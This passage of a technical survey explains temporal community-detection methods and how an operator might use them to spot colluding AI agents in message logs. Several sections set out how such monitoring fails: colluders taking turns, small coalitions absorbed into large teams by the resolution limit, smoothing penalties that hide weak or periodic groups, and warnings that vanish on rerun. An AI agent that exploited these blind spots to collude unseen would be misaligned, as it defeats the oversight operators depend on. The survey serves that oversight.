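The fixed limit was five minutes, except for reposts, where the best simple method linked accounts that reposted an author within 60 seconds. Fading weights over four layers ranked first. But for mentions and hashtags, five-minute windows did considerably better than fading weights, and five-minute windows on mentions ranked first overall across all six measures. Much of the four-layer method's advantage may therefore come from combining several types of action, which also means the analyst doesn't have to guess which type is best.

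Iannucci and colleagues also simulated six colluding accounts among 40 ordinary ones. When the colluders took turns being active, the method split them into two groups if it used only one type of action, but found the whole group when it used two. Colluding agents could take turns too, and short-lived agents might do so unintentionally.

With fading weights, an operator can define a tie without choosing a time window, but still needs one to track groups. Summing the weights over the whole record produces a single graph, which doesn't show when a group formed. To follow groups over time, the operator would have to recalculate the weights for each day or hour.

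### Searching at several time scales

Methods of another kind work from the timestamped links themselves, which researchers call a link stream. Longitudinal modularity, covered in the next section, scores groups directly on such data. Boudebza, Cazabet and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Stable Communities in Link Streams at Multiple Temporal Scales*, still use windows, but of many lengths, so the analyst does not have to pick one. The longest is a third of the whole record, and each further length is half the one before. At each length, the method follows the same steps:

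1. Run Louvain on every snapshot and keep only well-separated groups.
2. Discard any group that largely repeats one already found for the same period.
3. Extend each remaining group forward and backward in time for as long as the same members remain sufficiently separate from the rest.
4. Accept the group if it lasts for at least three windows.

The measure of separation is the share of the members' edge ends that belong to edges inside the group. In the earlier example of two triangles joined by one edge, each triangle has seven edge ends, and six of them belong to edges inside it. Each triangle therefore scores 6/7, or 0.86, which passes the first step's threshold of 0.7.

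Boudebza and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 100 nodes and 5,000 time steps, in which they had planted groups that lasted from 10 to 1,250 steps. They scored each result from 0 to 1 by how well it agreed with the planted groups. With five groups, the method scored 0.91, while the best single window length scored 0.47. With 50 groups, the scores were closer, at 0.54 and 0.45. The test favoured the method because the planted groups were designed to exist at very different time scales.

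They then applied it to face-to-face contacts in a primary school, recorded every 20 seconds. On the day they examined, the groups that lasted more than two hours matched the school classes. Groups that lasted between half an hour and two hours appeared mostly at lunch, and shorter ones mostly during breaks. Some of the lunch and break groups included children from different classes, and an analysis using only a coarse time scale would have missed them. Among AI agents, the long-lasting groups would probably be the assigned teams. A brief group with members from several teams may interest an operator more, although it could also be routine contact, like children from different classes mixing at lunch.

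The method was not designed for live monitoring. It needs a finished record because it starts with the longest windows and extends groups in both directions. The three-window rule also delays detection, which takes half an hour of data with ten-minute windows and three days with daily windows. A group's members must stay the same throughout, which is a problem if agents restart or replace each other.

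An operator who needs early warnings could run ordinary snapshots of several lengths at the same time, perhaps one minute, one hour and one day. This would cover both brief and slow coordination, but each added length makes it more likely that unrelated agents will look like a group. Any test of whether a group could have appeared by chance therefore has to account for the number of lengths tried.

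## Finding groups that change over time

After cutting a log into snapshots, an analyst has to find the groups in each one. The main choice is how much the groups in one snapshot should depend on the other snapshots. Rossetti and Cazabet sort the methods into three families on this basis. A method can run live if it reports the groups in a snapshot as soon as the snapshot ends.

| Family | What the groups at time *t* depend on | Can it run live? |
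|---|---|---|
| Instant-optimal | Snapshot *t* alone | Yes |
| Temporal trade-off | Snapshot *t* and earlier ones | Yes |
| Cross-time | All snapshots, including later ones | Only by repeating the whole analysis for each new snapshot |

### Clustering each snapshot separately

The simplest approach is to run an ordinary group-finding algorithm such as Louvain on each snapshot, then match the groups across snapshots using the rules in the next section. Each run is independent, so an operator can process many snapshots at once. The approach also suits early warning, because it can detect a new group as soon as the group's ties are dense enough in a single snapshot. For live monitoring, however, the operator must match each snapshot's groups only with those from earlier snapshots. Some methods compare snapshots that are far apart, so new data can change agents' past group assignments.

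However, the results are unstable. A network usually has many divisions with nearly the same modularity, and a tiny change in the data can make an algorithm return a different one. Rossetti and Cazabet describe an experiment in which Thomas Aynaud and Jean-Loup Guillaume removed a single node from a co-authorship network with 9,377 nodes and 24,107 edges. About 2,000 nodes changed groups with Louvain, and about 500 and 3,000 did with two other algorithms. If a network of agents behaved similarly, one agent finishing its task could make a fifth of the others appear to switch groups.

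One remedy is to run the algorithm many times and choose among the results. Cambe, Grauwin and colleagues did this with scientific publications, linking any two that shared at least two references, in *Exploring and comparing temporal clustering methods* (2020). They ran Louvain 100 times on each five-year window and kept the run whose groups best continued those of the previous window. For 6,582 publications on wavelets, this gave 36 lasting groups, the same number as in the reference classification, while a single clustering of the whole record gave 27. Equal numbers don't prove that the groups were the same. For publications from a university in Lyon, the method gave 97 groups where the reference had 17.

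After the first two windows, each choice depends only on the current and earlier windows, so a monitor could use this method live if it can do 100 runs per snapshot. Another option is to keep only the agents that are grouped together in most runs. These stable cores are easier to follow, but a colluder with weak ties to the others may be left out.

### Balancing the present against the past

Temporal trade-off methods reduce the instability by preferring groups that resemble the earlier ones. In 2006, Deepayan Chakrabarti, Ravi Kumar and Andrew Tomkins proposed a general form of this idea, which they called evolutionary clustering. For each snapshot $G_t$, the method looks for the division $C_t$ that maximizes

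$$sq(C_t, G_t) - cp \cdot hc(C_{t-1}, C_t)$$

The snapshot quality, $sq$, measures how well the division fits the current snapshot, and could be the division's modularity. The history cost, $hc$, measures how much the division differs from the previous one. The analyst sets how much the history cost matters with the change parameter, $cp$. When $cp$ is zero, the method is the same as clustering each snapshot separately.

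FacetNet, which Yu-Ru Lin and colleagues introduced in 2008, uses a closely related formula and lets an agent belong partly to several groups. It minimizes

$$\alpha \, CS + (1 - \alpha) \, CT$$

where $CS$ measures how badly the groups fit the current snapshot and $CT$ measures how much they have changed. Suppose that moving one agent to a new group would give $CS = 0.30$ and $CT = 0.20$, while leaving it in place would give $CS = 0.36$ and $CT = 0$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the total is 0.280 for moving and 0.288 for staying, so the agent moves. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the totals are 0.270 and 0.252, so it stays. The same messages can therefore produce a warning or no warning, depending on a number that the analyst chose beforehand.

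Other methods in this family have no explicit penalty for change. Some cluster a blend of the current snapshot and earlier ones, so old ties fade gradually. Others apply local rules that update only the groups near a new or removed edge. A third approach starts Louvain from the previous snapshot's groups instead of single agents, which is faster and usually keeps groups similar from one snapshot to the next.

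Starting from the old groups could hide a new coalition. Suppose five colluders come from five different teams, and each pair of colluders shares one edge. Each colluder also has ties to its own team worth 1.5 edges more than chance predicts, which the score loses if the agent leaves. The table shows the change in score, in edges, when some of them leave their teams to form a new group, ignoring the few edges that chance would produce among the colluders.

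| Colluders in the new group | Edges among them | Team ties lost | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 | +2.5 |

The score rises only if all five agents move. An algorithm that starts from the old teams and moves one agent at a time can get stuck, because the first moves lower the score.

Cazabet and Rossetti nevertheless consider this family the best choice for continuous monitoring, because it runs live and gives steadier groups than clustering each snapshot separately. They also warn of "avalanche" effects, in which each division builds on the one before and the groups drift away from what the current network supports. An operator could check for drift by regularly clustering a recent snapshot from scratch.

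### Clustering all snapshots together

The easiest way to use the whole record is to add all the snapshots into one graph, but this can erase groups that were obvious at the time. *Temporal stability of network partitions* (Petri and Expert, 2014) gives an example with two blocks of ten nodes. For 20 time steps, nodes can contact only others in their own block, with probability 0.01 per pair per step. Then, for one step, they can contact only nodes in the other block, with probability 0.18 per pair. The cycle then repeats.

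Each cycle has an average of 18 contacts inside the blocks and 18 between them. With these averages, the division into two blocks has a modularity of 0.5 during the first 20 steps and 0 over the full cycle. Two teams of agents that work separately and then exchange results would disappear from the summed graph in the same way.

Cross-time methods avoid this by clustering all the snapshots at once while keeping them distinct. The best known is multilayer modularity, which Peter Mucha and colleagues introduced in 2010. The analyst makes a copy of every agent for each snapshot, links each copy to the same agent's copy in the next snapshot, and chooses a weight, $\omega$, for these links. An algorithm then divides all the copies into groups, so one group can extend over many snapshots and an agent can change groups between them.

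Brabant, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Modularity, a Modularity for Link Streams*, give the full formula. When every link in time has the same weight, it is equivalent to

$$Q = \frac{1}{2\mu}\left[\sum_s \sum_{i,j \text{ together in } s}\left(A_{ijs} - \frac{k_{is}k_{js}}{2m_s}\right) + 2\omega K\right]$$

The first part is the ordinary modularity calculation for each snapshot $s$. $A_{ijs}$ is the weight of the edge between agents $i$ and $j$, $k_{is}$ is the degree of $i$, and $m_s$ is the total edge weight in the snapshot. $K$ is the number of links in time whose two ends are in the same group, and $\mu$ is the total weight of all edges and links in time. The snapshots don't affect each other if $\omega$ is zero, and no agent changes groups if it is very large.

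Cross-time methods give the most coherent histories, but as Cambe and colleagues point out, the groups they find at one time can change depending on what happens later. This makes the methods unsuitable for live use. An operator could rerun the method on all the data so far whenever a new snapshot arrives, but each rerun would take longer than the last and might contradict earlier reports.

Dynamic block models also usually analyse the whole record at once. A block model assumes that every agent belongs to a hidden block and that the chance of a tie between two agents depends only on their blocks. In the dynamic version, agents can move between blocks from one snapshot to the next. Members of a block have similar patterns of contact, but they don't need to have many ties to each other. For example, a coordinator and the 20 agents it gives orders to would fit a model with two blocks, even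 if the 20 never contact each other.

However, Rossetti and Cazabet report that the models in which agents change blocks keep the number of blocks and their densities fixed for the whole period. If membership and density could both change freely, two different accounts might fit the data equally well. For example, if block 1 is busy on Monday and block 2 on Tuesday, either the blocks' densities changed or all the agents swapped blocks. Fixing the densities removes this ambiguity, but the model then poorly represents a coalition that forms halfway through the record or whose members contact each other increasingly often.

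Longitudinal modularity, which Brabant and colleagues introduced, works directly on individual contacts and doesn't require snapshots. One version is

$$Q_L = \frac{1}{2m}\left[\sum_C \sum_{u,v}\left(L_{uv}^C - \frac{k_u k_v}{2m}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{T_u^C\,T_v^C}}{T}\right) - \lambda \sum_u \eta_u\right]$$

$L_{uv}^C$ is the number of contacts between agents $u$ and $v$ while both belong to group $C$. The next term is the number expected by chance, which depends on each agent's total number of contacts, $k_u$ and $k_v$, and on the share of the whole record, $T$, that each spent in the group. $\eta_u$ is the number of times agent $u$ switches groups, including returns to an earlier one, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each switch.

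Longitudinal modularity is better suited to bursts of activity than multilayer modularity because of its chance term, the expected number of contacts. It bases this number on the agents' activity over the whole record, whereas multilayer modularity uses only their activity in the same snapshot, so a sudden burst between two normally quiet agents stands out. The same groups also get the same score however finely the analyst divides the data, so analysts can compare results from different window lengths.

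Brabant and colleagues tested the score on five days of contacts among students from nine high-school classes. They compared groups found by multilayer modularity with groups found by clustering each snapshot separately. The multilayer groups scored higher, which is unsurprising because both the multilayer method and the new score favour groups that continue over time. The version of the score shown above was highest for multilayer groups from five-minute windows with a relative coupling weight of 1. The division into school classes also scored relatively high, but not the highest. Without the penalty for switching, the highest-scoring result had 23,564 communities, far too many to describe the school usefully.

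### How long smoothing delays a warning

A preference for stable groups can delay the discovery of a new member, and the delay is easy to calculate with multilayer modularity. Suppose that in each snapshot an agent exchanges two messages with a colluding group, where chance predicts 1.1, and one message with its old team, where chance predicts 0.5. Its ties exceed chance by 0.9 with the new group and by 0.5 with the old team. Moving the agent to the new group therefore gains $b = 0.4$ per snapshot, but loses $\omega$ once because it breaks one link in time. The formula counts each tie and each link in time twice, which does not affect the comparison between $b$ and $\omega$.

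After $n$ snapshots, the move has gained $nb$, so it appears in the best division only when

$$nb > \omega, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{\omega}{b}$$

With $\omega = 1$, this requires more than 2.5 snapshots, so the move appears after the third. A temporary visit is harder to detect. An agent that joins the group and then returns to its old team breaks two links, so the visit appears only if $nb > 2\omega$. A one-snapshot visit therefore stays hidden unless $b > 2\omega$.

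| Snapshots with the new group | Total gain | Agent is still there (cost 1) | Agent has returned (cost 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Not visible | Not visible |
| 2 | 0.8 | Not visible | Not visible |
| 3 | 1.2 | Visible | Not visible |
| 6 | 2.4 | Visible | Visible |

The row for three snapshots shows how a warning can disappear. If the operator reruns the method after the third snapshot, the agent appears in the colluding group. If the agent then returns to its team, and its ties there are again stronger by 0.4 per snapshot, the next rerun places it in its old team for every snapshot. The operator should save the result of every run, because the final history may omit something that an earlier run correctly reported.

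Three snapshots span three hours with hourly windows and three days with daily windows. Shorter windows don't necessarily give a faster warning, because each contains fewer messages and $b$ may fall.

A new coalition can take longer to appear than a new member of an existing one. In the example of the five colluders, forming the group gains 2.5 edges per snapshot but breaks five links in time, a loss of 5 when $\omega = 1$. The total gain only equals the loss after two snapshots, so the group appears after the third. If four of them already formed a group, the fifth would gain four edges, lose team ties worth 1.5 and break one link. The gain would exceed the losses in the first snapshot, so its move would appear immediately.

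Trade-off methods can miss weak but lasting changes altogether. Suppose a method compares each snapshot only with the previous division and applies a penalty of 1 for every agent that moves. An agent with $b = 0.4$ stays in its old group in the first snapshot, because 0.4 is less than 1. The method repeats the same comparison in each later snapshot without accumulating the gains, so the agent stays there however long it works with the colluders. The five colluders would also go undetected, because their gain of 2.5 never exceeds the penalty of 5.

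With longitudinal modularity, the delay in detecting a move between groups depends on the number of contacts. Brabant and colleagues used a penalty of $\lambda = 2$ in their tests, so each switch lowers the score by as much as one contact inside a group raises it. A lasting move must therefore gain more than one contact beyond chance, and a temporary visit must gain more than two because it involves two switches. Agents that exchange many messages in a minute could pass this threshold quickly, while a pair that communicates once a day would take longer.

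For early warning, an operator should probably use separate clustering with repeated runs, or a trade-off method with a low penalty for change. Either choice will produce more false changes, which the operator can later compare with a smoother history. Heavy smoothing is better for an investigation after the event, when a delay of three snapshots no longer matters.

### Groups too small for modularity to find

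Even without smoothing, modularity can overlook a small group in a large network. Santo Fortunato and Marc Barthélemy described this problem, known as the resolution limit, in 2007. It follows from the chance term in the formula. Suppose that two groups have degree sums $d_1$ and $d_2$ and that $e$ edges join them. Merging them changes modularity by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{e}{m} - \frac{d_1 d_2}{2m^2}$$

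The merger therefore raises the score whenever

$$e > \frac{d_1 d_2}{2m}$$

In a large network, the number of edges expected by chance between two small groups can be less than one. A single edge between them is then more than expected, so the highest-scoring division puts them in one group.

Five colluders who all talk to each other have ten mutual edges. If one of them also has an edge to an honest team, the five colluders' degrees add up to 21. In a network of 100,000 edges, merging them with the team raises modularity if the team's degrees add up to less than 200,000/21, or about 9,524. A team of 98 agents who all talk to each other is below this limit, with a total of 9,507. Maximizing modularity would therefore put the five in the same group as the 98 because of a single edge, despite the ten edges among the five.

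For two groups of equal size joined by one edge, the limit is a degree sum of $\sqrt{200{,}000} \approx 447$ each, or about 223 internal edges. Any group that the algorithm returns with fewer than about 447 internal edges could therefore be two separate groups. Longitudinal modularity has the same limit when no agent changes groups, because it then reduces to ordinary modularity on the summed graph.

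Shorter snapshots help because they contain fewer edges. In a snapshot with 1,000 edges, a single edge would still merge the five colluders with a fully connected team of ten, but not with a team of 11. But a short snapshot may also leave out the colluders' own ties.

Another remedy is to multiply the chance term by a resolution parameter, $\gamma$. Two groups then merge only if $e > \gamma d_1 d_2/2m$, so a higher value gives smaller groups. In the network of 100,000 edges, $\gamma$ must be above about 105 to separate the five colluders from a fully connected team of ten. But an honest team with 1,000 internal edges, 200 of them between its two halves, would split once $\gamma$ exceeded 40, so no single value can separate the colluders and keep this team whole.

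Running modularity again inside each group it finds can also work. The group that merges the five with the team of 98 has only 4,764 edges, and splitting the five from the team raises modularity within that subnetwork. This second search fails if the colluders belong to different teams and the first search has already separated them. It can also divide honest teams into meaningless parts.

An analyst can instead replace the chance term with a fixed density. In the constant Potts model, which Vincent Traag and colleagues studied in 2011, two groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ members merge only if

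$$e > \gamma n_1 n_2$$

The size of the whole network no longer matters. Separating the five colluders from the team of ten requires $\gamma$ to be greater than 1/50, or 0.02. If the larger honest team has two halves of 50 agents each, with 200 edges between them, it stays together as long as $\gamma$ is below 200/2,500, or 0.08. Any value between 0.02 and 0.08 works for both. However, the operator must choose a minimum density without knowing how dense the colluders' ties are, and the method will split honest teams whose contact is sparser than that minimum.

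All these remedies return more small groups, most of which will probably be harmless. Reading their messages takes time, and a search over thousands of small groups is more likely to find some that arose by chance.

### A neural method for large networks

Cross-time methods that work on individual contacts are slow because they have to place every agent in a group at every moment it is active. Zhong, Mondragón and Clegg (2026), in *Scalable dynamic community detection on temporal graphs using graph neural networks*, use machine learning to reduce this cost. A graph neural network is a model that describes each node partly by combining information about its neighbours. Their method gives an agent a separate description for every time it has a contact, in these steps:

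1. For each agent and time, collect the agent's nearest contacts before and after that time.
2. Have the neural network turn this information into a list of numbers, which represents a point in space.
3. During training, bring two points closer together if short chains of contacts link the agents more strongly than their activity would predict, and move other pairs apart.
4. Divide the finished points into a chosen number of clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around centres.

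Training also compares the wider patterns of contact around the two agents. Removing either part of the training made the results worse in every artificial network used in this test.

Zhong and colleagues compared the neural method with GenLouvain, which searches for high multilayer modularity, and LAGO, which does the same for longitudinal modularity. On artificial networks with known groups, the neural method generally recovered the groups better, though GenLouvain did well when there were only a few time slices. The researchers gave GenLouvain the exact times when the groups changed, an advantage it would lack on real data. LAGO exceeded the 60-minute time limit on larger networks. The running times are not directly comparable because the neural method ran on a graphics processor and the other two ran on an ordinary processor.

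The largest test used computer science publications from 2016 to 2025. The network had 2,295,529 authors and 13,129,037 co-authorship links, which suggests the method could handle a very large population of agents. Five runs gave similar groups, with an average agreement of 0.82, where 1 means identical. Nobody knows the true groups in this network, so agreement between runs shows only that the method is consistent.

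The number of clusters is a more serious problem for finding small coalitions. Zhong and colleagues tried different numbers and chose 15,000, which gave the highest longitudinal modularity. Each cluster then has an average of at least 153 authors. Clusters can vary in size, but a coalition of five could easily go unnoticed inside one. An operator could use more clusters, but that would carry the same risk of splitting honest teams.

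The method also cannot currently run live, because it uses later contacts to analyze each moment. The neural network it builds on originally used only past contacts, so a live version seems possible. That version would still need a way to add new points without reorganizing the old clusters, and the published tests don't show how accurate it would be.

### Uses on AI agents so far

Some studies of AI agents already use community detection, but for purposes that don't require a warning. As mentioned earlier, *TerraLingua* finds groups in a graph of an entire simulation. Its edge weights depend on how important the researchers considered each kind of contact:

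| Event between two agents | Weight added |
|---|---|
| Seeing each other | 0.1 |
| Sending a message | 0.5 |
| Giving energy | 1 |
| Stealing energy | −1 |
| Exchanging an artifact | 5 |
| Being parent and child | 10 |

A single family tie counts as much as 20 messages. Agents live for at most 100 time steps, while a run can last 3,000, so a chain of parents and children can extend a community over many generations. The researchers intended this because they were studying how culture persists.

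The study uses the Speaker-Listener Label Propagation Algorithm, in which agents repeatedly pass labels to their neighbours and remember the ones they receive. An agent that ends up with several frequent labels belongs to several communities. In most experimental conditions, hardly any agents belonged to more than one community, and the highest average share was 5.3%. The algorithm used the absolute values of the edge weights, so repeated theft could link two agents just as repeated gifts could. A monitor would do better to put gifts and thefts in separate layers.

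The communities corresponded to a difference in behaviour. On average, 40.6% of the agents in an artifact's community read it, compared with 6.0% of agents outside. This evidence is only partly independent of how the communities were found, because exchanging an artifact added a large weight to the edge between two agents.

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used community detection to test whether labels divide a group. They had groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents, drawn from up to five families of language models, play two games. In one, the agents had to agree on a leader, and in the other, they voted to remove agents one at a time. All the agents in a game succeeded or failed together, so none had a reason to favour its own family.

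In every round, each agent voted and told two others its choice. The researchers added weight to the edge between two agents whenever the recipient's next vote matched the vote it had just heard about, so the edges reflected possible influence as well as contact. They ran Louvain once on the graph of each complete game and measured how closely the communities matched the model families.

When the agents could see family labels, the communities followed those labels in all 24 experiments of 50 games each. This was also true when the researchers assigned false labels, and in additional tests with colour names. Without labels, the communities did not follow the model families in any of the 12 experiments. On a scale where 0 means no match beyond chance and 1 means a perfect match, scores were 0.02 to 0.08 without labels. With true labels, they were 0.24 to 0.53 in the leader game and 0.55 to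 0.76 in the removal game.

These results suggest that an operator can find unplanned groups from votes and message recipients, without reading the messages. But a tracker might also flag factions that result from a harmless design choice, as these did, even though the agents had a common goal. Del Giudice and colleagues also knew which labels to compare with the communities. Louvain returned groups in the unlabelled games too, and an operator without a list of likely divisions would have had more trouble telling that those groups did not reflect the model families.

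Because each graph covered a whole game, the study doesn't show when the factions formed. A snapshot of each round would contain very little data. Nine agents send only 18 messages per round across 36 possible pairs, and only messages followed by a matching vote add to an edge. A tracker would have to combine several rounds, or use one of the smoother methods and accept a later warning.

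## Deciding whether a group is the same group as before

Clustering gives an operator a separate list of communities for each snapshot. The lists don't show whether a community on Tuesday is the same group as one on Monday, so the operator needs a rule for matching them. Cross-time methods do this matching themselves, but methods that run live usually need a separate step for it. The choice of rule affects how long each group seems to last, and therefore which groups trigger a warning.

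### Matching by overlap

The usual rule compares the members of two communities, $X$ and $Y$. Their overlap, known as the Jaccard index, is the number of agents in both divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

The overlap score for two communities is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no members in common. Zhong and colleagues used it to link communities of authors from one year to the next, and they describe matching by shared membership as common practice.

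Suppose A, B, C, D, E and F form a community. In the next snapshot, the algorithm returns two communities, {A, B, C, G} and {D, E, F}. The first shares three members with the old community, and together they contain seven agents, so the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. For the second, the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5.

Greene, Doyle and Cunningham (2011), in *Tracking the Evolution of Communities in Dynamic Social Networks*, match two communities if their overlap is above a threshold. The log then depends on the threshold:

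| Threshold | Communities that match | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3/7 | Both | The group split |
| At least 3/7 but below 1/2 | {D, E, F} | The group continued with fewer members, and {A, B, C, G} is new |
| 1/2 or higher | Neither | Two new groups appeared, and the old one is missing |

The agents behaved identically in all three cases. At exactly 1/2, the result also depends on whether the rule accepts an overlap equal to the threshold. The method in *Tracking and Predicting Evolution of Social Communities* (Goldberg, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does, so it would match {D, E, F}.

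Other methods don't need a threshold. Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007), in *Quantifying social group evolution*, studied phone calls among more than four million people and papers by more than 30,000 scientists. They matched each pair of successive snapshots in three steps:

1. Combine the edges of both snapshots into one joint graph.
2. Find the communities in the joint graph.
3. Within each joint community, match the old and new communities, starting with the pair that overlaps most.

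This works because the method's clustering algorithm, clique percolation, builds communities from small sets of fully connected nodes. Adding edges can only enlarge or merge such communities, so each old or new community lies inside exactly one joint community, which the Louvain algorithm does not guarantee.

If all seven agents in the example fell into one joint community, {D, E, F} would keep the old identity because it has the larger overlap. Zhao, Sala and colleagues (2012) use a similar rule in *Multi-scale Dynamics in a Massive Online Social Network* for communities that split on Renren, a Chinese social network. The piece most similar to the original community keeps its identity, and the others count as new.

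A rule that allows only one heir needs a way to break ties. In the example, both pieces would have an overlap of 1/2 without G. *On community structure in complex networks* (2019) notes that ties are not uncommon, because a community can only have a whole number of members. An operator could break a tie by choosing the piece that contains the group's most active agent. Without a tie-breaking rule, the result may depend on the order in which the program reads the communities.

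### Events in the life of a group

Palla and colleagues listed six events that can happen to a group, and later researchers added a seventh, a return after an absence. The table gives simple rules for all seven, based on those of Greene and colleagues, who give 10% as an example of a significant change in size.

| Event | Rule | Possible harmless cause among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | A community matches no earlier group | Agents start a shared task |
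| Death | No community matches the group for $d$ snapshots in a row | The task ends |
| Growth | The matching community is more than 10% larger | The operator adds agents |
| Contraction | The matching community is more than 10% smaller | Some agents finish early |
| Merge | One community matches two or more groups | Two teams combine their results |
| Split | Two or more communities match one group | A team divides its work |
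| Return | A community matches a group that was missing | Agents wake up on a schedule |

Each event could also be part of collusion. Some detected events will be false, because an unstable clustering algorithm can split a group whose contacts have hardly changed.

A method that matches only neighbouring snapshots misses groups that return after a gap. Suppose P, Q and R form a community in the first snapshot, do nothing in the next two, and resume contact in the fourth. The method compares the fourth snapshot with the third, finds no earlier group and records a birth. *Group Evolution Discovery in Social Networks* (2013) deliberately treats such cases as one group dissolving and another forming. With hourly snapshots, a coalition that met every three hours would look like a series of unrelated groups, none more than an hour old, so a rule that flagged only lasting groups would never flag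 it.

Greene and colleagues avoid this by keeping the latest version of every group, which they call its front, and comparing new communities with all the fronts. P, Q and R then match their front from the first snapshot, with an overlap of 1. In their tests, Greene and colleagues counted a group as dead after it had been missing from three snapshots, so the group of P, Q and R would survive. *Modularity-based approach for tracking communities in dynamic social networks* (2023) tested the method without this limit, so a group could return at any time.

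A long memory gives each new community more old groups to match by accident, but a short one can drop groups that are only pausing between scheduled runs. For example, agents that wake briefly every four hours leave three empty hourly snapshots between visits, so with $d = 3$ the tracker would declare their group dead. The operator should set $d$ higher than the number of snapshots in the agents' usual pauses.

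Groups often disappeared and later reappeared in the phone records that Greene and colleagues studied, which covered about four million subscribers in six four-week snapshots. Depending on the threshold, apparently 16% to 34% of the groups that appeared more than once were missing from at least one snapshot in between.

A small group can also seem to disappear when it is merged into a larger one. In the earlier resolution-limit example, a single edge was enough for modularity to put five colluders in the same community as an honest team of 98. The team's overlap with the combined community is 98/103, or 0.95, while the colluders' is 5/103, or 0.05. With any usual threshold, the log would show that the team continued and the colluders' group disappeared, even though the colluders were still in contact.

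Zhao and colleagues attribute every community death on Renren to a merger. In 80% of mergers, the smaller community was less than 0.5% of the size of the larger one. Their data included new friendships but not ended ones, so communities had few other ways to disappear. In message logs, more groups would probably stop communicating instead. In 99% of mergers, the community joined the one to which it already had the most edges, so an operator who loses track of a small group should first check the group it had the most edges to.

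Measuring overlap in both directions also helps. *Influence of the Dynamic Social Network Timeframe Type and Size* (2012) describes a method that calculates what share of the old group is in the new community and what share of the new community came from the old group. It gives more weight to important members and records the old group's death only if both shares are below 10%. Ignoring the weights, the shares for the five colluders are 100% and about 5%, so the method would not record a death.

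### Choosing the threshold

The phone records show how strongly the threshold affects the results. The communities in each snapshot were the same in every row of this table:

| Threshold | Groups recorded | Share seen in more than one snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,014,651 | 46.4% |
| 0.3 | 2,306,976 | 27.7% |
| 0.4 | 2,626,672 | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 2,900,921 | 9.7% |

An operator who investigated every group seen more than once would have to check about 935,000 groups at the lowest threshold and 282,000 at the highest.

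If a group stays the same size but replaces a share $s$ of its members, its overlap with its earlier self is

$$J = \frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a group therefore doesn't count as the same group if it replaces a third or more of its members between snapshots. With a threshold of 0.1, it can replace up to about 82% and still count.

Greene and colleagues used artificial networks of 15,000 nodes with planted groups to test how turnover affects matching. When 30% or more of the nodes changed groups at each step, matching with a threshold of 0.5 did worse than ignoring time and clustering one combined graph. Matching with a threshold of 0.1 recovered the groups almost perfectly, with a slight decline only when half the nodes changed groups at each step.

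But a threshold of 0.1 can wrongly match small coalitions. The planted groups started with 20 to 60 members, so two that shared one member had an overlap of at most 1/39. Two groups of five that share one agent have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, and would match. A single agent that moved from team to team could link several unrelated groups into one long history.

Small groups also fail a high threshold more easily, because each replacement changes a larger share of their members. Replacing one member gives an overlap of 0.82 for a group of ten, 0.67 for a group of five and only 0.5 for a group of three. An operator could use a lower threshold for small groups but require at least two shared members, although a pair that loses one member would still fail this test.

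Goldberg and colleagues chose their threshold by applying the same matching to random communities. At 0.25, most chains of random communities lasted no more than three steps. They used records of scientific papers, films, blogs and Wikipedia edits, so 0.25 may not suit AI agents. An operator could repeat the procedure on the agents' own logs.

### A group that replaces all its members

Even with a good threshold, matching each snapshot with the one before can lead to an odd result. Suppose a group of ten agents replaces one original member in every snapshot. Nine of the ten members stay each time, so the overlap with the previous snapshot is always 9/11, or 0.82. The overlap with the original group keeps falling:

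| Members replaced | Overlap with the previous snapshot | Overlap with the original group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0 |

After ten snapshots, the log still shows one continuous group, although no original member remains. This is a version of the ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one.

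Goldberg and colleagues give an argument for treating it as one group. They assign each chain of communities a strength from 0 to 1, and call the chain valid if its strength reaches the threshold. They then assume three things:

- A chain that repeats the same community has a strength of 1.
- A chain is no stronger than any part of it.
- If two valid chains have a community in common, the first part of one chain, up to that community, can join the later part of the other to make a valid chain.

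A chain is therefore exactly as strong as its weakest link. By the second assumption, it can't be stronger. It can't be weaker either, because if the analyst sets the threshold at the weakest link's strength, every link is valid, and by the third assumption they join into a valid chain. So the group of ten has a strength of 9/11 however long the replacements continue.

Someone who thinks a group is defined by its founders would reject the third assumption, because it ignores everything that happened before the common community. The theorem shows what an operator accepts by matching only successive snapshots, but it doesn't settle the puzzle.

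The puzzle has a second part, in which someone builds another ship from the old planks. Cazabet and Rossetti apply it to communities by supposing that the original members meet again as a separate group. Successive matching treats the group with the new members as the original. A method that looks for similar communities at any time is more likely to choose the reunited members. Greene and colleagues' method would miss the reunion if the original members had left one at a time, because it compares new groups only with the latest version of each existing group, which by then would contain only replacements. In their survey, Rossetti and Cazabet call any answer to the puzzle "necessarily arbitrary".

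Human groups can survive complete turnover. Palla and colleagues found that large communities lasted longest when their members kept changing, as in a school or company, while small ones lasted longest when their members stayed. One small group of scientists had a core of three people who worked together for 52 months. Goldberg and colleagues also found that small, stable communities with strong internal ties lasted longest. However, even a small group of AI agents might survive rapid turnover, because a replacement can receive its predecessor's complete memory.

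### Which kind of identity suits short-lived agents

An operator can define a group's identity by its recent members, its founders, a stable core, or a channel or goal that its members share. The table compares these definitions in three situations, with a threshold of 0.5 for the first two.

| Identity depends on | Ten members, one replaced per snapshot | The founders meet again later | All runs end between two snapshots |
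|---|---|---|---|
| Recent overlap | Same group throughout | New group | Lost |
| Founding members | Lost at the fourth replacement | Same group | Lost |
| Stable core | Lost when the core leaves | Same group if the core returns | Lost |
| Shared channel or goal | Same group while it keeps the channel or goal | Same group only if it resumes the old channel or goal | Same group if new agents take over the channel or goal |

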